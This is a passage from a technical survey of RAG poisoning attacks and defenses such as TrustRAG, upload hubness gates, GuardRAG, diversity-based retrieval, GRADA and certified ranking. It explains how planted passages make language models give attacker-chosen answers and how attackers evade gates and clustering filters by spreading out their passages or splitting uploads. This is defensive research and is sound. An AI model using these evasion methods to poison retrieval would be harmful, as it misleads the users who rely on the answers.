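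To see what a defense changes, Dahal and Xiong ran each query four times, with and without planted passages and with and without the defense. They adapted TrustRAG to their setup, including its step for resolving conflicts between passages, and planted one passage per question on HotpotQA. The defense blocked 20 attacks, but the attacker's answer appeared in 20 other responses that had not contained it without the defense. The number of responses containing the attacker's answer therefore stayed at 60 out of 100. Counting only blocked attacks would have made the defense look useful, and comparing only the totals would have hidden its effect on individual responses.

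Both counts came from searching each response for the attacker's answer, so they include responses that mention it only to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 responses that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the blocked attacks but only 6 of the new successes. In the other 14 apparent successes, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning it. GPT-4o mini, judging all 100 responses, found that 35 endorsed the attacker's answer without TrustRAG and 11 with it. Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61.

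It is less clear whether TrustRAG kept the system useful. On 200 HotpotQA questions with no attack, the judge could not determine whether 147 of the responses with TrustRAG were correct, compared with 80 of those without it. Of the responses it could assess, 29 of 53 were correct with TrustRAG and 87 of 120 without. These responses cover different sets of questions, so the figures suggest a loss of accuracy but do not establish one.

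## Screening documents before they enter the index

A system can check each document once, when someone uploads it, and keep suspicious ones out of the index, whereas a filter that runs at query time has to repeat its work for every search. At upload, nobody has yet asked the question the attacker is targeting, so the check needs some other sign that the document will do harm.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, proposed an upload gate that looks for hubs, which rank highly for unusually many queries. The operator keeps a set of $M$ reference queries. For each one, $q_j$, the system stores $\tau_j$, the similarity of the k-th best document now in the collection. A new document $d$ would enter the top-k for $q_j$ if its similarity to $q_j$ were above $\tau_j$. The gate computes the share of reference queries for which this is true:

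$$h(d) = \frac{\left|\{\, j : E(d)^{\top} q_j > \tau_j \,\}\right|}{M}$$

The gate quarantines a document $d$ if $h(d)$ is above a threshold $\theta$. $h(d)$ is a reverse-neighbour count, meaning the number of queries that would have $d$ among their nearest documents.

Pathak and Sharma tested the gate on 100,000 documents, mostly about finance and medicine, with 5,571 reference queries and k = 10. They set $\theta$ so that the gate would stop 1% of a sample of ordinary documents, which gave a value of 0.0007, or about four reference queries. This is well above the average, because the reference queries have only 55,710 top-ten places for 100,000 documents, so the average document appears in the top ten for about half a query.

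| Uploaded documents | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| Hubs aimed at queries of all kinds | 100% |
| Hubs aimed at one topic, main setting | 100% |
| Hubs written as text with HotFlip, average of five runs | 91% |
| Random documents from the collection | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 0% |
| Naturally occurring hubs | 86% |

The gate stopped 862 of the 1,000 natural hubs, which were the documents that the collection's queries retrieved most often. A false-positive rate of 1.2% on the whole collection would be about 1,200 documents, so natural hubs probably account for most of the gate's mistakes. Some may be vague pages that turn up too often, but others may be pages that many users need. The count can't distinguish either kind from an attack, and Pathak and Sharma leave them to a separate check on where each document came from.

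The gate also needs enough reference queries on each subject. The COVID-19 part of the collection had only 50 queries, and a hub aimed at that subject could pass because it reached so few of them. The gate adds only about 3% to the time needed to index a document.

### Scanning an existing index

An operator can run a similar count over documents already in the index. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that runs 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to higher ranks. The scanner also measures whether the queries that retrieve an item cover unrelated subjects, and whether the item keeps appearing after small random changes to the queries.

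Ten hubs made with Zhang and colleagues' method were planted in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Nine of the ten hubs ranked among the ten most suspicious items, and all ten ranked in the top 20. A million MS MARCO passages were also scanned with nothing planted, and 99.9% of them scored 5.0 or less, while the hubs in the smaller tests had scored 13 to 17. This suggests few false alarms at scale, although the two sets of scores come from different collections.

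A planted hub can affect any search made between scans, and an upload gate is meant to close that gap. The scanner also has trouble with hubs aimed at a single subject. When ten of these were tested alongside 15 harmless hubs that covered many subjects, the scanner ranked none of the ten among its ten most suspicious items. Restricting the sample queries to the right subject brought all ten to the top, but the operator has to know which subject to examine or try each in turn. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that a document retrieved for very few queries may escape detection.

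### Ten documents around one query

An attacker who targets only one query doesn't need a hub. Two months after proposing their gate, Pathak and Sharma (2026) showed in *Coverage Is Not Containment* how to get past it. Their attacker targets a single query, $q^*$, and knows the encoder, the reference queries and the threshold.

In the simplest attack, the attacker submits a document whose vector equals the target query's vector, $q^*$. The gate admitted such a document for 50.6% of the 10,200 queries tested, most often when few reference queries were nearby. When the gate rejects the document, the attacker can move its vector slightly away from the average direction of all queries, so that it is close to fewer of them. After the median shift needed to pass the gate, the vector still had a cosine similarity of 0.986 with $q^*$.

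To take the whole top ten, the attacker surrounds the shifted point $c$ with several documents:

$$d_i = \frac{c + \delta g_i}{\lVert c + \delta g_i \rVert}$$

Here $g_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $c$, and $\delta$ sets how widely the documents spread. With a small $\delta$, each planted document had a cosine of about 0.98 with the query, while the tenth-best honest document had about 0.68. Ten planted documents took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places. None was a hub, and all ten passed the gate in 99% of cases.

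In that test the researchers inserted vectors directly, but they also ran the attack with ordinary text. For each query they wrote ten passages containing the query's words followed by the claim that the correct answer is ZQX-77341, an invented code. All ten passed the gate and filled the top ten results. The language model Qwen2.5-7B then gave the code for 88% of the target queries, and never gave it without the passages. A perplexity filter would not have helped, since the passages had a median perplexity of 33, lower than the 41 for genuine text.

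This attack is close to PoisonedRAG's method of copying the question into each passage, with enough passages to leave the model no legitimate evidence. The 88% figure applies only to a system that checks documents one at a time. Ten passages with the same query words and the same claim are nearly identical, so comparing uploads with one another would probably catch them.

### Spreading the documents out

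Pathak and Sharma next added a check that measures how similar each document is to others in the same batch of uploads. They set the threshold using batches of real documents about one topic. The check caught every tightly packed attack.

The attacker can respond by increasing $\delta$. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, which gives

$$\cos(d_i, c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \cos(d_i, d_j) \approx \frac{1}{1+\delta^2}$$

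The similarity between two planted documents is the square of their similarity to the centre of the group. As the attacker spreads the documents out, their similarity to each other therefore falls faster than their similarity to the target query.

Pathak and Sharma then added a third check, which counts the reference queries that several documents in a batch would all reach. The table lists the two formulas and the results of one run against all three checks.

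| Width $\delta$ | Cosine with the centre | Cosine between documents | Top-ten places taken undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

At widths of 0.55 and 0.70, the similarity check caught nothing and the shared-query check stopped a little over half of the documents. At 1.00, a third of the documents no longer reached the top ten. Over five runs, the attacker's best width gave it 4.5 of the top ten places. Stricter thresholds didn't reduce this figure at any false-positive rate up to 10%. It fell to zero only when the gate flagged any two documents that shared a reference query, but that rule also stopped every honest batch.

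The attack did better on a general web collection, where it took 7.8 places, and with five different encoders, where it took between 7.6 and 9.3. Pathak and Sharma rebuilt the reference queries and thresholds for these encoders. An attacker can also keep the documents from being checked as a batch. Large indexes often run on several machines, and if each machine checks only its own uploads, ten documents sent to ten machines are never checked together. Uploading them weeks apart from different accounts should have a similar effect.

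A real attacker has to write text, though, and can't place vectors at will. The ten texts must all match the query and support the same answer while differing from one another as much as the table requires. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, give some idea of how hard this is. They had a language model write groups of six passages that support one false answer in different words. A filter for shared words caught none of the groups. A filter for cosine similarity under E5 did much better, depending on its threshold:

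| Cosine threshold | Planted groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

So rewording alone usually leaves passages similar enough for the filter to catch, with a moderate rate of false alarms on honest documents. False alarms are somewhat more likely than that rate suggests, because six honest documents form 15 pairs and any pair could set off the filter. The passages were also written only to differ in wording, not to lower their embedding similarity.

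In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similarity check against attackers who tried to evade it. CleanBase scans a whole collection, links documents that are unusually similar, and removes any group of three or more that are all linked to each other. Across six collections, it removed 1.9% of honest documents and missed 5.7% of PoisonedRAG's copied-question passages. When the attacker knew the method and had full access to the retriever, CleanBase missed 96.1% of that attacker's passages. But evasion weakened the attack. With no defense in place, the evasive version changed 38.7% of answers, about a fifth fewer than the 48.8% changed by the ordinary white-box version.

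### Proposition 1

Pathak and Sharma argue that no better check at upload could solve the problem. Their Proposition 1 covers every defense that decides from two things only: the embeddings of the documents uploaded together, and the reference queries. Let $\mathcal{A}_\delta$ be the probability distribution of batches of $m$ attack documents with width $\delta$, and $\mathcal{B}$ the distribution of batches of $m$ legitimate documents on one topic. The recall of a defense $D$ is the probability that it flags a batch from $\mathcal{A}_\delta$, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags one from $\mathcal{B}$. For every such $D$ and every $\delta$,

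$$\mathrm{recall}_{\mathcal{A}_\delta}(D) - \mathrm{FPR}_{\mathcal{B}}(D) \le \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{A}_\delta, \mathcal{B})$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The argument runs as follows:

1. At upload, the defense has only the embeddings and the reference queries. The target query has not arrived, so nothing shows whether users want documents on this subject.
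2. Whether the defense flags a batch therefore depends only on that information, and perhaps on chance. Flagging is an event like any other, so its probability under the two distributions can differ by at most TV. This proves the inequality.
3. The attacker chooses $\delta$, and will choose the width that makes attack batches most like honest ones.
4. At that width, the two are almost the same. An attack and an honest upload on a niche subject are both groups of fairly similar documents in a region that few reference queries cover. TV is therefore close to zero.
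5. It follows that the defense catches attacks hardly more often than it stops honest uploads. If TV were 0.03, a gate with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch at most 4% of attacks.

The inequality is correct, but it holds for any detector and any two distributions, so on its own it implies nothing about retrieval. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the claim that honest niche uploads look like attacks, which has to be tested with evidence about what people upload.

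### Do honest uploads look like attacks?

Pathak and Sharma tested the claim by training a classifier on thousands of batches. Its inputs included the similarities within each batch, the batch's overall shape and its position relative to the reference queries. The classifier separated attacks from batches of real documents perfectly, even when the real documents covered niche subjects with few reference queries nearby.

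The classifier failed on a different set of "legitimate" uploads, which the researchers made by moving the vectors of real documents on one topic to the kinds of places that the attack uses. Its AUROC against these batches was 0.46, no better than guessing. When the researchers set it to flag 1% of a mixed stream of honest uploads that included the moved batches, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the moved batches.

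A classifier's failure doesn't prove that the total variation (TV) distance is close to zero, because a better classifier might succeed. A larger problem is that nobody wrote documents whose embeddings match those moved vectors. The batches that did consist of real documents were easy to distinguish from attacks.

How well a gate works in practice depends on how often honest uploads land where attacks do. Suppose these uploads make up a share $s$ of all honest batches. A gate that flagged everything in those places would catch nearly every attack at a false-positive rate of about $s$. If $s$ were 0.5%, it would easily meet the 1% limit. The classifier did badly because the moved honest batches were much more common than that in the test. If it flagged no other honest batches, as its perfect record on them suggests, the moved ones made up about a quarter of the stream (1% divided by 3.8%).

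Some benign pages probably fall in those places, such as FAQ pages that open with a user's exact question. But without a count of real uploads there, it is unclear how much the proposition limits a gate in practice.

### Watching demand

Pathak and Sharma propose a detector that monitors search results for two measures once people search. Recency is the share of a query's top-k results that entered the index recently. Demand is the number of distinct queries that retrieve the same group of new documents. A new group that fills the results for one query and appears for almost no others is suspicious.

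They attacked 300 queries and added 300 batches of genuine new documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught every attack, whereas the upload classifier had caught 4.2%.

The method assumes that genuine new documents attract a variety of queries. In the test, 714 harmless queries retrieved genuine new documents, about 2.4 per batch, which is not far above the one query per attack. The method may therefore have depended heavily on recency, since an attack fills all ten places with new documents at once.

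Demand for legitimate documents can be very low. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.4 million search requests from AI agents and found that 38% of distinct queries occurred only once and 54% at most three times. These figures don't test the detector directly, because two differently worded queries can retrieve the same new documents and count as separate demand. But repair notes for a rare machine may answer a question that one engineer asks once a year, and they would look like an attack to the detector.

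The detector also needs time to observe demand, because the first query to reach a group of new documents doesn't show whether others will follow. The system can use the documents and risk giving the first user a planted answer, or hold them back and delay any legitimate information they contain. If the attacker targets a question that only one person will ask, an alert after the answer is too late to protect that person.

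Pathak and Sharma name several ways to evade the detector but did not test any of them. An attacker with access to the search box could imitate demand by sending queries that retrieve the planted documents. If the average honest batch attracts 2.4 queries, a few rewordings of the same query might be enough. This would be harder inside a company that ties each query to an employee, because the detector could count people instead of queries. Waiting would also work, since documents eventually stop counting as recent.

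The attacker could also choose queries that already have demand, by targeting a popular question or by writing documents that serve several related ones. Such documents could pass both defenses, because the upload gate stops only documents that reach too many queries and the demand detector flags only groups that reach too few. About half of the test queries served as reference queries, so a document retrieved for six queries would reach about three reference queries on average. That is below the gate's limit of about four, and six queries is more than twice the demand for an average honest batch.

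### Controls outside the proposition

Proposition 1 doesn't apply to a gate that uses other information, such as the uploader's identity or the text itself. A fact-checker could compare a document's claims with trusted references before the document enters the index. It might well reject an invented code offered as the answer to a medical question, but it would have less evidence for judging a plausible claim about something new.

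The proposition also doesn't cover checks on the passages retrieved for a query, which can still be inaccurate even though they can use the query. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested a check that looks for groups of retrieved passages that are similar to each other and to the query. With three planted passages per question, removing the most suspicious group cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%, counting only cases in which planted text had reached the top five. It also cut accuracy with no attack from 32.8% to 19.2%, because legitimate passages about the same fact form groups too. A more cautious setting kept accuracy at 31.5% but let the attack succeed 33.1% of the time.

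Admission can also be temporary. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes new documents searchable at once, then hides them at a deadline unless a slower check has approved them. In a test where the slower check had fallen behind, the deadline cut the median number of times searches returned planted documents from 34 to 7. The deadline limits how long an unchecked document stays visible, but a planted document that passes the check remains searchable until someone discovers it. Xu and colleagues require the check to cover content as well as source, because an insider with valid credentials can upload false documents.

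## Requiring diversity among the retrieved passages

An attacker who wants to fill the top five results for one query needs five passages that all match it, and texts that match the same query tend to resemble one another. The upload checks for coordinated documents test for this resemblance before any query is made. A retriever can also use it at query time by limiting how much the returned passages repeat one another. Similar planted passages would then take fewer of the top-k places.

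Common retrieval software already includes such limits, but to reduce repetition rather than to block attacks. Plain top-k search often returns several versions of the same text, such as a news story republished by many outlets, and these take up room that other useful passages could have filled. In *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming*, Lu and Sidiropoulos (2026) name maximal marginal relevance and determinantal point processes as the two most widely used remedies.

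### Two ways to penalise repetition

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which dates from 1998, picks passages one at a time. It starts with the passage most similar to the query. From then on, if $S$ is the set of passages already chosen, it picks the passage $d$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(d,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\,\mathrm{sim}(d,s)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the query, and the second penalises similarity to the closest passage already chosen. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

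Suppose a planted passage with a cosine of 0.95 to the query comes first, and the two terms have equal weight ($\lambda = 0.5$). The table compares three candidates for second place.

| Candidate | Cosine with the query | Cosine with the first passage | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the planted passage | 0.94 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Honest passage | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Varied planted passage | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

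MMR rejects the near-copy, even though it matches the query best. If the attacker had planted only copies, MMR would choose the honest passage. It chooses the varied passage instead, which is less similar to the query than the near-copy but differs enough from the first passage to score highest.

When $\lambda$ is above about 0.69, even the near-copy beats the honest passage. A low $\lambda$ can favor passages that have little to do with the query. With equal weights, a barely relevant passage with cosines of 0.30 and 0.10 would score 0.10 and beat all three candidates. Systems usually reduce this risk by applying MMR only to passages that have already ranked highly.

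A determinantal point process scores a whole set of passages together. In the version that also accounts for relevance, each passage is represented by an arrow that points in the direction of its embedding and is as long as its similarity to the query. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the square of the volume that its arrows span. This volume is large when the arrows are long and point in different directions, and almost zero when they are nearly parallel. In the example, the first passage spans a squared area of 0.03 with the near-copy, 0.34 with the honest passage and 0.36 with the varied planted one, so these three rank in the same order as under MMR. Finding the most probable set is NP-hard, so in practice systems add passages greedily, as they do with MMR.

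### How much planted passages can differ

Two passages that both lie close to the query can't be far from each other. In the example, the first planted passage is 18.2 degrees from the query and the varied one is 28.4 degrees from it, so they are at most 46.6 degrees apart. In general, if two unit vectors have cosines $a$ and $b$ with the query, their cosine with each other is at least

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

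For 0.95 and 0.88 this gives 0.69, so the varied passage, whose cosine with the first is 0.70, is already about as different from it as it can be. To reduce the cosine between the two passages to 0.55, the attacker would have to make the second less similar to the query, lowering its cosine with the query from 0.88 to 0.78, the level of the honest passage.

The limit tightens as the number of passages grows. If $m$ passages all have a cosine of $b$ with the query, the average cosine between them is at least

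$$b^2 - \frac{1-b^2}{m-1}$$

At $b = 0.88$, two passages can have a cosine as low as 0.55 with each other, but five must average at least 0.72.

A diversity rule restricts an attacker more when planted passages face strong competition from honest ones. On a subject with many good pages, planted passages have to match the query closely to rank at all, which makes them similar to one another. If the best honest passages have a cosine similarity to the query of only 0.65, five planted passages at that level could have an average similarity to one another as low as 0.28, which would leave little similarity for a diversity rule to penalize.

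### Testing diversity by itself

Sung and colleagues seem to have run the only direct test of MMR alone as a security measure. MMR left the retrieval success rate unchanged in the configuration they tried, but that rate is a severe measure for MMR. MMR always keeps the top-ranked passage, so when a planted passage ranks first, the rate would be the same even if MMR cut five copies to one. The test also stopped at retrieval, so it can't show whether the model's answers would have changed.

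Among defenses that compare passages with each other, the stronger results come from larger filters that delete or demote whole groups of passages. There is therefore very little evidence on how much a plain diversity constraint improves security.

More is known about how diversity affects retrieval when nobody is attacking. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo et al., 2026) compared several methods on the same lists of candidate passages. When the lists contained few near-duplicates, MMR and determinantal point processes lowered relevance in nearly every case and also covered less of the evidence needed to answer the questions. Diversity helped when near-duplicates crowded the list and the question required more than one piece of evidence. One question required the articles on George V and the 1925 Birthday Honours, a list of British awards. Plain search returned five Birthday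 Honours lists from different years. MMR with equal weights on relevance and diversity replaced four of them with less relevant pages, such as the one on Edward VII, and still missed George V.

On HotpotQA, requiring diversity became worthwhile once roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the passage pairs in a list had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Five near-identical planted passages in a list of 100 would form 10 of its 4,950 pairs, or 0.2%, so an attack that uses close copies could reach this range by itself.

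Brouillette and colleagues propose diversifying only when the top-k contains fewer distinct documents than the question needs. This avoids most of the drawbacks of diversifying, but a question that needs only one document, such as PoisonedRAG's example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", never triggers the rule. Brouillette and colleagues were studying ordinary search, not attacks. In a system that adopted their rule, diversification would give no protection on single-document questions, for which planted passages are easiest to write.

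### Removing tight groups

The first stage of *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to delete a whole group of near-copies, whereas MMR would keep one of them. It splits the retrieved passages into two clusters with k-means and treats an unusually tight cluster as suspicious. Before deleting that cluster, it checks how much wording the passages share, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. In the second stage, a language model compares the remaining passages with information it learned in training and discards those that conflict with it.

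The table gives answer success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B and five retrieved passages.

| Planted passages | No defense | Clustering stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering, the first stage, works well against several planted passages, but a single passage doesn't form a cluster. In a separate measurement, the first stage almost never identified a single planted passage, so something other than clustering probably caused the drop from 73% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave single passages to the second stage.

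Two related filters rely on similarity between passages. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) removes documents that lie too close to the centre of their cluster. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents RAGDefender, which needs no extra language-model calls. RAGDefender reduced the success rate of attacks against Google's Gemini from 89% to as little as 2%.

*GuardRAG*, from October 2026, adds an explicit limit on repetition to the clustering. It works in four steps:

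1. Retrieve ten passages where the system needs five, to bring in more honest text.
2. If two passages have a cosine of 0.98 or more, drop the lower-ranked one.
3. Group the rest by distance. The cutoff adapts to each query. The method lists every passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, finds the largest gap in the sorted list and sets the cutoff in the middle of the gap. If the cutoff would exceed about 0.70, it groups nothing.
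4. Among groups of three or more, delete the one with the highest suspicion score.

The score multiplies three quantities,

$$\cos(q, \mu)\,\times\,\log(n+1)\,\times\,\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the group, $n$ its size and $\sigma$ the average distance of its members from the centre. A large, tight group close to the query scores highest.

In one example, five planted passages stated that the footballer Peter Schmeichel was named World's Best Defender in 1992, when he was named best goalkeeper. Each planted passage had a neighbour within a distance of 0.37, while the other passages were at least 0.61 from their nearest neighbours. The cutoff fell at 0.49, so the five planted passages formed the only group. The model answered correctly after they were removed.

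With five planted passages per question and Llama 2 13B, this defense cut PoisonedRAG's success from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA, from 80% to 2% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 8% on MS MARCO. Clustering accounted for most of the reduction. In a HotpotQA test with three planted passages, clustering just the top five passages lowered attack success from 76% to 8%, while retrieving ten passages without filtering lowered it only to 74%. The extra passages mattered more for accuracy, which was 60% with clustering alone and 86% with the full method. The researchers did not test the removal of near-duplicates separately, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

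### Passages written to differ

In its last step, GuardRAG never deletes a group of two and deletes only one group per query. An attacker could exploit both limits. The researchers first tried splitting five planted passages into a group of three and a group of two, with different content in each. This barely helped the attacker, who succeeded 6% of the time. GuardRAG still removed 99% of the planted passages, which suggests that the two groups usually merged into one.

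A white-box attacker evaded the defense more often by writing 15 candidate passages per question and using feedback from the defense to choose five that were spread out but still ranked well. GuardRAG's poisoned document filtering rate, the share of retrieved planted passages that the defense removes, fell to 72.0%, compared with 95% to 100% for PoisonedRAG's copied-question passages. The defense reduced the white-box attack's success rate from 77% to 23%. Spreading the passages out made them slightly less likely to be retrieved, with at least three reaching the top ten for 93% of questions, compared with 100% for the simpler attack.

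*Divide and Doubt*, published a month earlier, describes an attack that produces varied passages without feedback from the defense. It plants five passages per question. Four support the false answer, each in a different style and with a different argument. The model that writes them receives a list of the styles and arguments already used. The fifth passage casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer without naming that answer, then cites a later check that favours the false one. A program measures how much wording the passages share and has the model rewrite any that overlap too much.

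The table gives answer success rates on HotpotQA, averaged over three language models.

| Defense | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Divide and Doubt, black-box | Divide and Doubt, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 2.3% | 29.0% | 36.3% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.3% | 26.3% | 38.0% |

The defenses still stop most of these attacks. Without a defense, the black-box version succeeded about 91% of the time. But varying the passages raised the success rate against them more than tenfold. Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested TrustRAG with passages written from varied prompts and found success rates of 9% or less. They relied on the prompts alone to produce variety, whereas this attack checks the variety of the whole set and revises it where needed.

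Making the planted passages more varied barely affected their retrieval. Under Contriever, the average cosine between planted passages for the same question fell from 0.90 to 0.71, yet about 98% of them still reached the top five. This is possible because five passages with an average pairwise cosine of 0.71 can each have a cosine of up to 0.88 with the query.

Shared wording appears to matter more than distance between embeddings, which doesn't fully explain the result. PoisonedRAG's white-box passages were already spread out, with an average cosine of 0.70, and TrustRAG stopped nearly all of them. HotFlip had probably pushed their Contriever embeddings apart by adding different tokens to texts with much the same content and wording. When the researchers dropped the limit on shared wording, the share of retrieved planted passages that survived the clustering filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%,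 while attack success without a defense hardly changed.

RAGDefender did badly in these tests even against ordinary PoisonedRAG passages, which succeeded 87% to 96% of the time. The system retrieved only five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the filter probably had almost no legitimate text to keep. Neither *GuardRAG* nor *Divide and Doubt* tests the defense from one paper against the attack from the other.

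### When honest sources agree

Good sources often give the same answer in similar words, so a filter that deletes tight clusters of passages can wrongly remove them. When no malicious passages were planted, TrustRAG's clustering stage kept between 67% and 88% of passages, depending on the collection and the encoder. Without the check for shared wording, it kept only about half, because k-means always splits the passages into two clusters, even when neither is malicious.

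*GuardRAG* tests how its defense treats correct passages that agree with one another. Accuracy on ordinary questions with no attack was 90%, and it stayed there when the researchers added near-identical copies of correct passages, which the defense's second step is designed to handle. When they added paraphrases of correct passages instead, the defense deleted 35.6% of the legitimate text and accuracy fell to 72%.

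During an attack, GuardRAG can also delete honest passages that resemble the planted ones. When asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, the system retrieved five planted passages naming Montgomery County, four honest ones naming Lehigh County, and an advertisement for apartments. The nine passages about the town's location formed one group, which GuardRAG deleted, leaving only the advertisement. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training.

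Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the opposite premise and treat agreement as a sign of honesty. A planted passage resembles the query, they argue, but has little in common with the honest passages retrieved beside it. Their method retrieves ten passages and links them in a graph. The link between passages $i$ and $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\mathrm{sim}(i,j) - \alpha\left[\mathrm{sim}(i,q) + \mathrm{sim}(j,q)\right],\; 0\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.4$$

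The subtraction penalises passages for matching the query too closely. A procedure based on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, then passes scores along the links, so well-connected passages rank higher. The language model receives the five highest-ranked passages.

In one set of measurements, honest passages had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, and planted passages had an average similarity of 0.35 to the honest ones. If the honest passages score 0.7 against the query and the planted one scores 0.9, the link between two honest passages is 0.26 and the planted passage has no link to either. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with one planted PoisonedRAG passage per question.

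| Collection | Attack success, no defense → GRADA | Accuracy with no attack, no defense → GRADA |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.0% → 10.0% | 64.3% → 50.0% |
| Natural Questions | 55.7% → 3.0% | 58.6% → 62.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% → 8.5% | 76.0% → 75.3% |

The loss on HotpotQA is large, probably because the two articles behind each question may have little in common. GRADA also depends on most passages being honest. Five similar planted passages would link to one another and raise each other's rank. Zheng and colleagues avoid this case by planting a single passage, arguing that a clustering step could first merge the copies. Varied passages like those in *Divide and Doubt* might not be merged, and might then support one another in the graph.

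Because MMR treats agreement as redundancy, it can even help an attacker who has only one passage. Suppose three medical sites give the correct dose of a drug in similar words and one planted page gives a dangerous dose. Plain search passes all four to the model, so correct pages outnumber the planted one three to one. MMR may keep the planted page but only one of the correct pages, and fill the other places with less relevant text.

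The three sites should count as three sources only if they checked the dose independently instead of copying it from one another. Their embeddings would look much the same either way. A limit on passages per source could keep all three sites while restricting an attacker who publishes from only one, if the system can identify each passage's publisher.

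## What can be certified about rankings and answers

Most evidence on defenses comes from tests, and a test covers only the attacks someone ran. A certificate is a proof that an output cannot change, or cannot fall below a stated quality, under any attack within a stated bound. It holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defense works.

A ranking certificate guarantees that certain documents can't enter the top-k. An answer certificate guarantees that malicious passages already in the top-k won't change the answer, provided there are few enough of them. Neither guarantee implies the other. A system can keep answering correctly with a planted passage in first place, and a ranking that no edit can change may still contain a false document that ranked highly from the start.

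### Certifying a ranking against edits

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) defined certified top-K robustness. A ranking has this property for a query if no permitted word substitution can move a document from below the top K into it. The paper's method, CertDR, averages a ranking model's scores over copies of a document with random words substituted. Its proof covers only attackers who replace words with synonyms from a list the defender knows.

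Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, removed the need for a list by hiding words instead of substituting them. Suppose a document $x$ has $T$ words. Each copy keeps $m$ of them, chosen at random, and masks the rest. If $x_H$ is the copy that keeps the words in positions $H$, and $s$ is a relevance score between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is the average over all such copies:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_H\left[s(q, x_H)\right]$$

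If an attacker changes $R$ words, a copy that masks all of them is the same as before. Only copies that keep at least one changed word can score differently, and their share of all copies is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{m} \Big/ \binom{T}{m}$$

The smoothed score can rise by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the average score of the attacker's version over the affected copies. If the document ranked K-th scores more than $\beta\Delta$ above the next one, the edit can't reverse their order.

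If each copy of a 50-word document keeps five words, changing two words in the document affects 19% of the copies, and changing three affects 28%. If the tenth document has a smoothed score of 0.70 and the eleventh has 0.45, changing two words in the eleventh cannot close the gap of 0.25, even if every affected copy gets the maximum score of 1. The guarantee does not cover three changed words. If the copies kept 35 words, changing one word would affect 70% of them, and the same gap would not guarantee the ranking against even that change.

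Heavier masking allows for more changed words but gives the ranking model less text to score. When Liu, Chen and colleagues masked more words on MS MARCO, a smaller share of queries had a certificate, but the certificates allowed more changes.

They report certifying over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to as much as 30% of the text. By their main measure, they certified the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. Ordinary search quality hardly changed. A score based on the rank of the first correct result fell from 34.3 to 34.1 on MS MARCO with 60% of words masked, while CertDR lowered it to 31.9.

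The proof is weaker than these figures suggest, because $\beta$ depends on words that the attacker has not yet chosen. Liu, Chen and colleagues estimate it from masked copies of the document they are certifying, so an attacker whose words score better than the document's own could exceed the bound. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would make the guarantee strict but much harder to obtain. In the 50-word example, changing 30% of the words affects 85% of the copies, and neighbouring documents are unlikely to differ in score by 0.85, so the main result probably relies on the estimate.

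The printed theorem also multiplies the bound by $1/\binom{T}{m}$, the probability of drawing one particular set of words. The derivation doesn't support this factor, because $\Delta$ already accounts for that probability. With it, the bound would be almost zero and nearly every query would be certified against any change. The published certification rates are far lower, so the code probably leaves the factor out.

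Smoothing also helped in practice. In a test of keyword stuffing, the attacker added words to the start of a document and cut the same number from the end, so that the attack counted as a replacement. Masking 90% of words reduced the attack's success rate at the top-ten cutoff from 92.9% to 11.9%.

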